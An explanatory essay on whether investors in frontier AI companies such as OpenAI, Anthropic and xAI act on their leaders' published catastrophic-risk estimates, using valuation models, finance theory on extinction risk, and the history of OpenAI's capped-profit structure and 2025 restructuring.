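# Whether investors in frontier AI companies act on the catastrophic risk estimates their leaders publish

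## The published risk estimates and how an investor could act on them

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general AI models. The best-known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which makes the chatbot Grok. Their leaders have warned for years that the technology could lead to catastrophe. Two of them, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have given probabilities, mostly between 10% and 25%.

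Investors have meanwhile paid more and more for a share in the business. OpenAI raised money in 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*). By June 2026 Anthropic had reached $965 billion, the figure in the title of a Bloomberg film, *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026). In September, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gave $2 trillion as Anthropic's possible value at its initial public offering. An investor who believed the leaders' warnings would presumably act on them. How they might act depends on exactly what the leaders have claimed, and those claims differ more than the similar percentages suggest.

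### What the leaders have said

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe. Some people mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

Amodei told Fortune (2023) in July 2023 that he expected things to go really well but saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". By October he was giving a range of 10% to 25% for a more specific outcome, something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023). Two years later, when an interviewer asked him on stage for his p(doom), he said he hated the term but gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", as Axios' *Amodei on AI*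 (2025) reported.

Amodei never gave a time frame or spoke of extinction in these answers. A civilization-scale catastrophe could kill a large part of humanity and still leave people, courts and stock exchanges. Journalists often ignore this distinction. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), for instance, gives the 10% to 25% as Amodei's probability that AI destroys humanity. Judging by the account in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei's long essay of January 2026 described particular dangers, including a biological attack with casualties potentially in the millions, but gave no overall probability for them.

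Musk has given more figures and kept less closely to any one of them. In Riyadh in October 2024 he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20%, without defining "bad" or giving a time frame. On Senator Ted Cruz's podcast in March 2025 he was asked about killer robots annihilating humanity, and his reply is the only one of these estimates with both a specific outcome and a time frame. Published versions of that reply differ. The transcript in Singju Post (2025) gives "maybe 10%" and ten years, while The Spectator's *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us* gives both 20% and "maybe 10 percent", in five to ten years.

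In July 2026, the editor of The Economist asked Musk about the 10% to 20% risk estimate. Musk said only that the risk was "not zero" and, when pressed, talked about the heat death of the universe (The Economist, *The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, 2026). The summary attached to a shorter transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), nonetheless lists 10% to 20% as his current view. In September he told China Media Group that the chance of a good outcome was about 90% and the chance of a bad one 10%, and that even a 10% risk deserved attention, according to the Russian outlet Life.ru (*Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин*, 2026).

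Musk also told The Economist that humans were unlikely to be in control in ten years' time. He does not count loss of control as doom, because he thinks an AI with good values would probably want people to prosper. Anyone who does count it as doom would have to put Musk's p(doom) above 50%.

The period an estimate covers matters as much as the outcome it describes. Estimates over different periods can be compared by converting them into an annual extinction hazard, the probability that extinction occurs in a given year if it has not occurred before. If the hazard h is the same every year, the probability p over T years is 1 − (1 − h)^T, so h = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T). A 10% probability over ten years is about 1.05% a year, and 20% over five years is about 4.4%, so the two ends of Musk's answer to Cruz differ by a factor of about four. A 2023 survey of AI researchers used a period of a hundred years,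 and according to Sizzltek wiki the mean answer was 14.4% and the median 5%. That median is about 0.05% a year, roughly a twentieth of the lower reading of Musk's answer. Amodei's range cannot be converted into an annual hazard.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declines to put a number on the chance that AI causes human extinction. In July 2026 he called it very low but would not be more specific (Manzione, 2026, *Sam Altman sull'intelligenza artificiale, rischio estinzione molto basso ma senza percentuali*). Asked in September whether it was 10%, he replied that he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate. He still called the risk "unacceptable" (Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'*). He had earlier sounded more pessimistic, saying he thought that AI would probably destroy the world eventually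 and that people would build some "great companies" before it did (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman*).

Sizzltek wiki gives the estimate of Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, only as "greater than zero". Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, has called the underlying risk "actually pretty high". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he added that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent the catastrophe. "Pretty high" therefore describes the risk before anyone responds to it, and doesn't show how likely he thinks a catastrophe is in the end.

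Eben Pagan's *What do AI company leaders think about extinction risk?* notes that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have all signed the same one-sentence statement. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published it in May 2023. It calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement clearly specifies the outcome, extinction, but gives no probability or time period, so someone who put the risk at one in a thousand could sign it in good conscience.

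All these estimates are personal views and do not commit the companies. An employee's estimate also cannot be used in place of a leader's. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher gave a probability above 10% that AI kills all humans within ten years, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. That is a stronger claim than any of Amodei's.

### Who the investors are and what they could do

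A venture fund pools money from pension schemes, universities and wealthy families, buys stakes in young companies and normally has to return the money within about ten years. Its managers share in the profits far more than in the losses. They expect most of their holdings to fail, and their greatest fear is missing the company whose value grows a hundredfold.

Strategic investors are also suppliers, customers or partners of the company. Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reports that Amazon and Google had committed billions to Anthropic. They also sell it computing power, so part of their money comes back as revenue. Selling their shares could damage a business relationship worth more than the shares.

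Sovereign funds invest a state's savings, sometimes over generations, and the government behind the fund may want data centres or access to the technology as well as a return. An index fund buys every company on a list in proportion to its market value, so its managers cannot exclude one that worries them. But a fund that owns the whole market also owns the businesses that an AI disaster would damage. Private savers mostly hold AI companies through such funds and their pensions, often without knowing it. A 30-year-old saver has a longer investment horizon than any venture fund but almost no influence.

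Savers and index funds mostly invest in a company at or after its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public. Before an IPO in the United States, the company must file a prospectus on Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The prospectus includes risk factors, which are passages that warn buyers of what could harm their investment. Anthropic's risk factors, public since October 2026, include existential risk to humanity. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. This lets them put safety before profit but doesn't necessarily require it.

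The simplest thing a worried investor could do is pay less. Someone who believed Amodei's range, and expected the shares to be worthless in the bad case, would bid 10% to 25% less than someone who dismissed the risk. A discount of that size is very hard to detect in this market because valuations can change by much more within months. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, xAI raised money at a valuation of $24 billion in 2024 and within months was in talks at about $40 billion, a rise of two thirds. An investor could also refuse to buy, or sell an existing holding, but this deprives the company of money only if nobody else will pay nearly as much. Another option is to hedge by buying something that gains value when the shares lose it. A hedge can work against a catastrophe that markets survive, but not against extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the payout.

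Other actions depend on influence. Before investing, an investor can demand safety terms such as a seat on the board, a right to see test results, or a condition that later instalments stop if the company skips its own safety checks. This option is open to a fund investing a billion dollars but not to someone buying ten shares through a broker. Shareholders can vote on directors and proposals, as far as their class of share allows. They can also press management in letters and private meetings, which usually leaves no public trace.

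A strategic investor has other ways to act. The US government intervened to prevent the wide release of Mythos, an Anthropic model, because of its cybersecurity risks. Musk told The Economist that Amazon spotted the danger and "called the White House". Musk competes with Anthropic and this is only his account, but if he is right, one of the company's main backers acted forcefully on a safety risk in a way that would not show up in any share price.

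### Four explanations for inaction

Investors who take no visible action may (1) doubt the estimates, (2) believe them but gain nothing by acting, (3) believe them and judge the upside worth the risk, or (4) act only on the part of the risk that would cost the company money. A high share price is compatible with all four explanations, so telling them apart requires looking at what investors say, what they sign and how they vote.

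Investors who doubt the estimates can be expected to neglect even the easiest actions. They would ask for no safety terms, ignore or oppose safety proposals at shareholder meetings, and pay the same price for shares before and after a warning. Some investors express their doubt openly. Fortune (2024) reported that Marc Andreessen, whose venture firm has invested in OpenAI and xAI, called the critics worried about AI safety "a cult". Doubt can also be milder. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", and an investor may reasonably decline to factor a guess into the price they pay.

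Investors may also suspect that the leaders do not mean what they say. When the Anthropic researcher's warning spread, weeks before the company's IPO, many people took it for what Axios described as "a calculated dose of fear marketing". On this reasoning, a product dangerous enough to end the world must be powerful enough to be worth owning. Amodei had already denied in the Bloomberg film that his warnings were marketing. He also argues in his January essay that the money at stake tempts powerful people to play down the dangers, so not all the incentives favour exaggeration.

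More statements from AI leaders cannot settle whether they believe their risk estimates. A costly signal might, meaning an action that is evidence of a belief because it would be expensive for someone who did not hold it. Musk's estimate of 10% to 20% in Riyadh was not a costly signal, since he was raising billions for xAI at the time and the remark did him no visible harm. Holding back a profitable model or founders signing away control of their company would be better evidence. Even these actions cost less than they appear to if customers reward the company for its caution.

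Investors who believe the estimates but see no gain in acting on them would invest exactly as Andreessen does, but they would say they were afraid. In their view, if one fund stays out, it gives up the profit, another fund takes its place, and the danger stays the same. Musk described his own position in nearly these terms when he told The Economist that he could not stop AI even if he wanted to, and that one could be sad about it or "join the club". Such investors would probably also welcome a rule that bound every company at once, because it would remove their reason for not acting.

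An investor who thinks the upside is worth the risk would oppose that rule, at least if it slowed progress. Musk took this view in the same interview, saying that if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome is abundance for all. Asked whether he would board one of his rockets if it had a 10% to 20% chance of blowing up, he said yes, but immediately added that nothing could be done about it. Real investors may well have similarly mixed views. The abundance argument is also awkward for shareholders, since Musk expects so much abundance that money will not matter in 2036. His interviewer doubted that the people who had bought his shares expected this. To make a profit, they need AI to become enormously valuable while money still buys things.

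The last possibility is that investors attend to the danger only where it affects the company's finances. A shareholder can lose no more than the price of the shares, however much harm the company does to other people. That harm matters to these investors only when it lowers the value of their shares, for example through a lawsuit after a cyberattack, a government ban, a refusal of insurance or a scandal that drives customers away. Such investors would often be well informed. They would ask about legal exposure and demand incident reports, and the share price would move on news of regulation but not on a warning of extinction. Amazon's call to the White House, if it happened as Musk says, fits this pattern as well as it fits concern for the public, because Amazon runs many of the computers that a cyberattack would hit.

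## Why a share price can stay high when extinction risk is believed

A share price depends on how much buyers expect the company to pay them and how likely they think they are to be alive to collect it. If buyers grow more afraid of extinction but also more optimistic about payouts, the price may not change. Under a standard valuation formula, a little more optimism is enough to offset the added fear.

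### A worked example

Suppose a company's dividends grow at a steady rate g, and buyers want a yearly return of r if the world survives. A share is then worth next year's dividend divided by (r − g). With r = 10% and g = 6%, it is worth 25 times that dividend.

Now suppose buyers come to believe there is a 25% risk of extinction over 20 years. If the danger is the same at every moment, the annual hazard h is −ln(0.75)/20, or about 1.44%. Adding h to r raises the denominator to r + h − g = 5.44%, and the share is worth the dividend divided by that figure. The multiple falls 26%, from 25 to about 18.4.

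If the same buyers also expect dividends to grow at 7.44% instead of 6%, the multiple returns to 25. Growth of about 9.9% for ten years and 6% after that would have the same effect. The price depends only on r + h − g, so an outsider who sees a multiple of 25 can't tell whether the buyers expect 6% growth and no extinction or 7.44% growth and a one-in-four chance that everyone dies. Growth forecasts for a young technology company easily differ by more than 1.44 percentage points.

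The discount also depends on when the danger comes. In the formula the hazard continues forever, but if it ended after 20 years the multiple would be about 20.6, a fall of only 18%. If the whole 25% risk came tomorrow, the multiple would be 18.75. An investor therefore cannot work out which discount to apply from an estimate with no period, such as Amodei's.

People worried about AI safety usually believe both that AI will become transformative and that this has a real chance of killing everyone, according to the American journalist Matthew Yglesias. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) argues that the first belief dominates for an investor. Such people have given him mostly optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. Some recommend options that pay off only if the whole stock market rises sharply. This evidence comes from one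 journalist's acquaintances, but their advice is consistent with their beliefs, which would raise both h and g in the example.

The example is simplified because it holds r fixed. Faster growth would probably also raise interest rates, and with them the return that buyers demand. This is one reason Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, consider it futile to infer beliefs about AI from share prices. They also point out that a successful AI company might not enrich its shareholders, because it may have capped their profits or the state may take those profits. The company that succeeds may also not be listed on a stock exchange.

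### Why selling AI shares does not protect a believer

Selling AI shares and buying something else doesn't help an investor who thinks AI may kill everyone. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) sets out a result from finance theory that shows why.

The explanation relies on the stochastic discount factor, which is the value today of one unit of money paid in a particular future state of the world. A dollar that arrives in a slump, when people are short of money, is worth more today than one that arrives in a boom. An asset's price is the probability-weighted average, across possible futures, of its payment multiplied by the factor for that future, or V = E[M × Y], where V is the price, M the factor and Y the payment.

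M, the weight investors give to a dollar in each possible future, is zero after extinction because nobody is alive to spend the money. Textbooks usually assume that M is above zero in every future, since otherwise an investor could get a chance of a payment for free. That is not a problem in the case of extinction, because a contract that pays a million dollars only after everyone is dead should be free.

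Take two payments due in 20 years, one from an AI company and one from a supermarket chain. Suppose that they would be worth $60 and $20 today if survival were certain. With a 25% risk of extinction before then, they are worth $45 and $15. Both have lost a quarter of their value, and the AI payment is still worth three times as much as the other. In general, the probability of survival multiplies both prices and cancels when one is divided by the other:

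V(Y) / V(Y′) = E[M × Y | M > 0] / E[M × Y′ | M > 0]

The relative price of two assets that pay out on the same date depends only on what investors expect in the futures where money still has value. An investor who believes in extinction risk and swaps AI shares for supermarket shares is just as badly off if the world ends. The swap makes sense only for someone who thinks AI shares are too expensive given what they will earn if people survive, and many who believe in the risk think the shares are too cheap.

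The same reasoning applies to a utopia. If AI made everything so abundant that money no longer mattered, M would also be zero, and in Andrews and Farboodi's model prices are the same whether investors expect utopia or extinction. Musk's prediction that money will not matter in 2036 should therefore reduce what his shareholders will pay in the same way as a prediction of extinction in 2036.

The result compares payments on the same date, but whole shares differ in when they pay. At r = 10%, a share whose dividend never grows is worth 10 times that dividend. The 1.44% hazard lowers the multiple to 8.7, a fall of 13%, which is half the fall for the share whose dividend grows at 6%. The growing share falls further because about 45% of its value comes from dividends more than 20 years away, compared with about 14% for the share without growth. An investor who believes the risk estimate therefore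 has some reason to prefer assets that pay early, or to save less and spend more now.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) derives this impatience formally. In its model, a purely selfish person discounts the future at a rate equal to their annual risk of dying plus the annual risk of human extinction. People who care about their descendants can partly offset the first risk by having children, but no one can offset the second. For a family of constant size, the discount rate equals the annual extinction risk, which is 1.44% in the example. The paradox in the title is that impatient people also value prevention less, because its benefits lie in the future. But prevention that works also lowers the extinction risk, which makes everything later more valuable.

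People who believe in extinction risk would be hard to identify by their lower savings. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, with huge variation between studies. Economists who model whole economies typically use about 5%. Adding 1.44 percentage points to that 5% would be noticeable if everyone shared the belief, but in a single household's savings the effect would be too small to distinguish from ordinary differences in patience.

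### One buyer's decision and everyone's risk

Refusing to buy shares might be worthwhile if it made the catastrophe less likely. But investors face a collective action problem, because they might all be better off if they all held back, yet each does better by buying.

Suppose a thousand investors each hold $1 billion of AI shares, and the risk of extinction would fall from 25% to 15% if all of them withdrew. One investor who withdraws alone would then lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points, provided nobody takes their place. American estimates of how much people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death imply a value of around $10 million per life. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses the same figure. At that rate, the lower risk is worth about $1,000 to the investor personally. If AI shares return one percentage point a year more than the next best investment, withdrawing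 costs the investor $10 million a year.

For the 340 million people in the United States, the same reduction is worth about $340 billion, far more than it costs. But the investor pays the whole cost and gets almost none of the benefit. If another buyer takes the shares instead, the benefit is even smaller. Most share purchases also give the company no money, because the seller is another shareholder. They help the company only indirectly, by keeping up the price at which it can sell new shares.

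Research into the danger has the same problem. A commenter on the essay by Chow and colleagues noted that funds pay analysts to find out which shares will rise, but no client pays to learn whether the world has a 1% or a 10% chance of ending. Share prices may therefore reflect a lot of research on next year's chip sales and hardly any on extinction.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) find that a benevolent planner acting for all humanity would pay heavily to reduce even a small extinction risk, and might give up transformative AI if the risk could not be brought to zero. Competing companies face the opposite pressure, because any company that keeps slow human decision-makers for safety's sake can lose its market to one that doesn't. Investors in these companies may agree with the planner about the danger and still buy shares, which is the second of the four explanations.

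### AI shares as insurance against AI

Some investors may buy AI shares because they fear that AI will take over their work. Their income would then fall just as the companies that own the AI became much richer, and the shares would make up part of the loss. Chen (2026) models this motive in *Hedging the Singularity*.

Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents generate all of the paper except the preface and most of one appendix. He gave them an outline and 25 tests, chose the best of five drafts, let the agents revise it, and corrected a few errors himself. In the preface, he reports several flaws in the result.

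In the model, a typical household lives partly from shares and partly from work. Each year there is a small probability of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI productivity. In the main example, a singularity raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. The fraction of all dividends paid by AI companies rises from 15% to 32%. Their dividends become 3.2 times as large, while those of other companies grow by a fifth.

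The household prices a share by adding up its value in three possible futures, each weighted by its probability. If neither a singularity nor extinction occurs, dividends grow at the usual 2%. After a survivable singularity, dividends jump as described, but the household's consumption falls. With the risk aversion the model assumes, that fall makes each dollar worth about 3.2 times as much to the household. Extinction adds nothing to the share's value.

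If the probability of a singularity is 0.1% a year and there is no extinction risk, AI shares are worth 10.4 times their dividend and other shares 9.8 times. If the probability is 1% a year, the multiples rise to 26.5 and 13.3, so AI shares cost about twice as much as other shares per dollar of dividends. The 26.5 comes from an exact numerical calculation. The paper's simpler formula gives about 76 because it wrongly assumes that AI dividends could jump just as much again in every later singularity.

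Extinction risk narrows this premium. If a fifth of singularities end in extinction, the multiples at 1% a year fall to 20.5 and 12.0, and their ratio drops from 2.0 to 1.7. AI shares have an advantage only in a singularity that people survive, and extinction risk makes that outcome less likely. An investor who buys AI shares as insurance against losing their job to AI would therefore pay less for them if they also feared extinction, but still more than for other shares.

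These extinction risks are much smaller than the leaders' estimates. A risk of 0.2% a year adds up to about 4% over 20 years, compared with 25% in the worked example.

The premium also depends on the household being unable to freely buy the stakes that founders and early investors hold privately, which make up much of the AI industry. If it could buy them, it could insure itself fully and most of the premium would vanish. The paper compares its figures with the technology-heavy Nasdaq index, which has risen roughly 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. This is weak support, because faster-growing profits would have had the same effect and both indices contain many AI companies.

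The flaws that Chen reports mostly concern how the paper handles extinction. The agents set consumption after extinction to zero, although leaving it undefined would be cleaner. A later proposition, that households may want to block AI development that is good for society overall, is wrong as written and holds only without extinction risk. That part of the paper gives extinction a value of zero and every possible level of consumption a negative value, so extinction counts as an improvement. Chen blames his own outline for the error in the proposition and says the agents assigned to find mistakes missed it. The price figures do not depend on this proposition. They show that fear of AI can raise the price of AI shares, but they do not measure how much of today's price comes from fear.

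### When the upside is worth the risk

An investor might also believe the estimates and think the risk is worth taking. Jones asks when a whole society should accept a risk of extinction in return for faster growth.

In his first model, society chooses how long to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and brings a 1% risk of extinction. Society should continue until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, which is the ratio of growth to risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is now worth about 6 years of consumption. This value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less.

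In Jones's model, how long society should run the AI depends on the annual risk of extinction and on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If the annual risk is 1%, society should then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a risk aversion of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, society should not start in either case. Jones says he made up the annual risks for illustration.

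His second model has a single, immediate risk. It gives the highest probability of extinction that society should accept, depending on what AI offers in return:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth a year | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

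In the model, infinite wealth justifies an extinction risk of only 7.1% at a risk aversion of 2. A person's wellbeing today is 6, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. Ordinary growth would eventually provide much of that gain anyway. The benefit of longer life has no such ceiling, so if AI halved the death rate and people lived 200 years on average instead of 100, even fairly cautious people should accept a risk of more than 25%.

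A 25% risk would thus be far too high for a cautious society if AI brought only money, but just about acceptable if it also doubled lifespans. This makes the third explanation possible, but it fits investors less well than it first appears, because people would get the cures and the longer lives whether or not they owned shares. These benefits may explain why an investor would oppose a ban on advanced AI, but not why they would pay a high price for the shares.

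Investors also tend to be rich, and in Jones's model the rich should accept less risk from AI. At a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes twice the American average values a year of life at 13 times their annual consumption. That is above the limit of 10, so they would not run the AI even at a risk of 1% a year. An investor who would take the gamble must be unusually tolerant of risk, expect much longer lives, or think the danger is smaller than the leaders say.

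### What prices can still reveal

Prices are more informative about harm that hits one company and spares the rest of the economy. Suppose the 25% risk over 20 years is that a court judgment or a government ban wipes out one AI company's shareholders. Its multiple falls from 25 to 18.4, as before, but an otherwise identical company without this risk stays at 25. Money keeps its value after the disaster, so an investor who sees the danger early gains by switching to the other company.

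High growth expectations can hide this risk too if one looks only at the level of the share price. A better guide is how much the price changes after a particular event, compared with rivals' prices. Even that change can be hard to interpret, because a government that blocks the release of a dangerous model also confirms that the company can build very powerful ones.

Loans avoid part of the problem because a lender is promised a fixed sum and gains little from faster growth. If one borrower has a 1.44% chance each year of failing and repaying nothing, that adds roughly 1.44 percentage points to its interest rate. An extinction risk of the same size affects loans to every borrower, so it tends to cancel out in a comparison of two loans of the same length.

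Disasters that damage the whole economy but leave survivors can also affect relative prices. An extra dollar is worth more than usual to people who have just lost most of their income, so assets that would still pay out after such a disaster cost more beforehand. Amodei's civilization-scale catastrophe could be of this kind. If so, investors who believed in it would have a reason to rearrange their portfolios that extinction would not give them.

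The economist Tyler Cowen thinks that worried people should already be buying put options, which give the right to sell at a fixed price and so pay off in a crash. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he recommends spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on them. He was replying to the writer Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees a small risk that it kills everyone. Chivers considers bets against the market terrible if the boom comes and pointless if everyone dies. Cowen answers that many of the bad scenarios include a period of great alarm, when the options could be sold at a profit before anyone dies. He suspects that people who refuse to buy them do not, deep down, expect things to be that bad. *You can't really bet on doom* accepts part of this argument, because a gradual catastrophe would probably harm the AI companies along the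 way.

Cowen's test works for people who expect a slow and visible disaster. Someone who expects a sudden end would have no chance to sell put options at a profit. Put options also wouldn't help someone who expects share prices to triple before the trouble starts, because options bought today would probably expire worthless long before the crash.

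## How OpenAI's limits on investor profit and control changed

OpenAI used to cap its investors' profits, and it told them that its mission came before those profits. It removed the cap in October 2025, after investors had made billions of dollars in funding conditional on a new structure. Uncapped shares are worth more to investors whatever they think about catastrophe, so their opposition to the old terms is weak evidence that they did not believe in the danger. They also kept investing after regulators insisted on strong safety controls.

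### The capped-profit company of 2019

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and it defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. By 2018 the board had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power the nonprofit needed, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general.

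In March 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit set up a company that could take investors' money, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated later investors' caps individually and expected them to be lower. In 2021 Altman said the cap was in "single digits", according to the post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*.

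The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of the directors could own a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors signed agreements that the company's duty to its charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, and to help it instead. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that it was willing to merge with such an organization even if its own investors got nothing.

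TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* quotes a later, even blunter warning in OpenAI's operating agreement. The agreement advised investors to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could be sure what purpose money would serve once AGI existed. heise online's *Investments are donations* notes that OpenAI also displayed the warning on its website.

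The warning does not mention extinction, but money losing its purpose would also make a shareholder's returns worthless. Investors could also read the passage as a legal disclaimer that would make it harder for them to sue if OpenAI put its mission first.

Investors' acceptance of these terms in 2019 is only weak evidence that they shared OpenAI's worries. Someone who invested at a valuation of $1 billion would have reached the cap of 100 times their investment only when OpenAI was worth about $100 billion, which must have seemed remote. The first backers included the venture firm Khosla Ventures and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, which gives money away anyway.

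Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. It became OpenAI's preferred partner for commercializing any technology short of AGI (Fortune, 2019). The nonprofit's board could decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licences would then end.

The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed its rules so that its cap on investor profit, set at 100 times the investment, would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate the cap would double about every four years.

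### The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed its chair, Greg Brockman, from the board. In a public statement, it said Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it hard for the directors to do their job. The statement gave no examples and did not mention a dangerous model.

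The investors had no vote on Altman's dismissal. Microsoft had by then committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did. Thrive Capital, a venture firm, had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. The dismissal put that deal and its large payouts to staff in doubt. According to press reports over the following days, Thrive, Khosla Ventures and Tiger Global pressed for Altman's return, and some investors looked into suing the board.

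Microsoft could put the most pressure on the directors. On 20 November its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors behind the dismissal, also signed the letter. The board still had full legal control of OpenAI, but the company could soon have lost almost all its staff.

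OpenAI announced late on 21 November that Altman would return. Only one of the directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the board, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined it. Microsoft received a nonvoting observer seat, which OpenAI says Microsoft gave up in July 2024.

Emmett Shear, whom the board had appointed as interim chief executive, said publicly that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Both accounts weigh against the view that investors overruled a board that was trying to prevent a catastrophe.

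Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, gave a somewhat different account in May 2024. She said that on several occasions Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, safety was part of the dispute, because the board could not oversee those processes without accurate information. But even on her account, the board was not reacting to a forecast of catastrophe, and investors did not have her explanation in November 2023. They saw directors dismiss a successful chief executive without saying why, which almost anyone with billions of dollars in a company would object to.

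A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations told California's attorney general in 2025 that OpenAI's staff had backed Altman to protect the value of their shares. OpenAI replied that there was "zero support" for this claim. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, asked the attorney general to investigate whether OpenAI's for-profit business now effectively controlled its nonprofit.

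### Funding that depended on a new structure

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation in a round led by Thrive. The press reported that investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not become a conventional for-profit company within two years. Within days, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so under state law Jennings represents its beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity.

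OpenAI's original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

In the next funding round, more money depended on OpenAI's restructuring. In March 2025, OpenAI agreed to raise up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, mostly from the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank. SoftBank announced that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. In September, TBPN Digest (2025) put the amount OpenAI could still lose at $19 billion.

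In its May 2025 letter, OpenAI told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on OpenAI changing it soon. OpenAI said the problem was that it could not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". It had a reason to stress this, because it wanted Bonta to allow the restructuring. Bloomberg had reported that investors wanted more of the October 2024 round than OpenAI was selling, but others could still have declined to invest.

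Opponents argued that the change would remove safeguards just as the danger grew. In April 2025, the Not For Private Gain coalition published *An Open Letter*, which cited OpenAI's statement that a misaligned superintelligence "could cause grievous harm to the world". In May, after pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all.

Investors who mainly wanted to end the nonprofit's control could be expected to withdraw or cut their commitments when they learned it would remain. SoftBank instead finalized a $41 billion investment two months after the restructuring, according to The Fletcher School. The profit caps were gone by then, but the nonprofit could still replace every director.

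### What the 2025 recapitalization removed and kept

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft holds roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors together hold 47%. All of them now own ordinary shares with no cap on profit.

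The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price. It receives significant additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

| | Capped-profit company | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' profits | Capped, at 100 times for the first investors | No cap |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | Its own capped stake and all profit above the caps | 26% of the shares at closing, plus the warrant |
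| Directors' duty on safety and security | Mission comes first | Only the mission counts |
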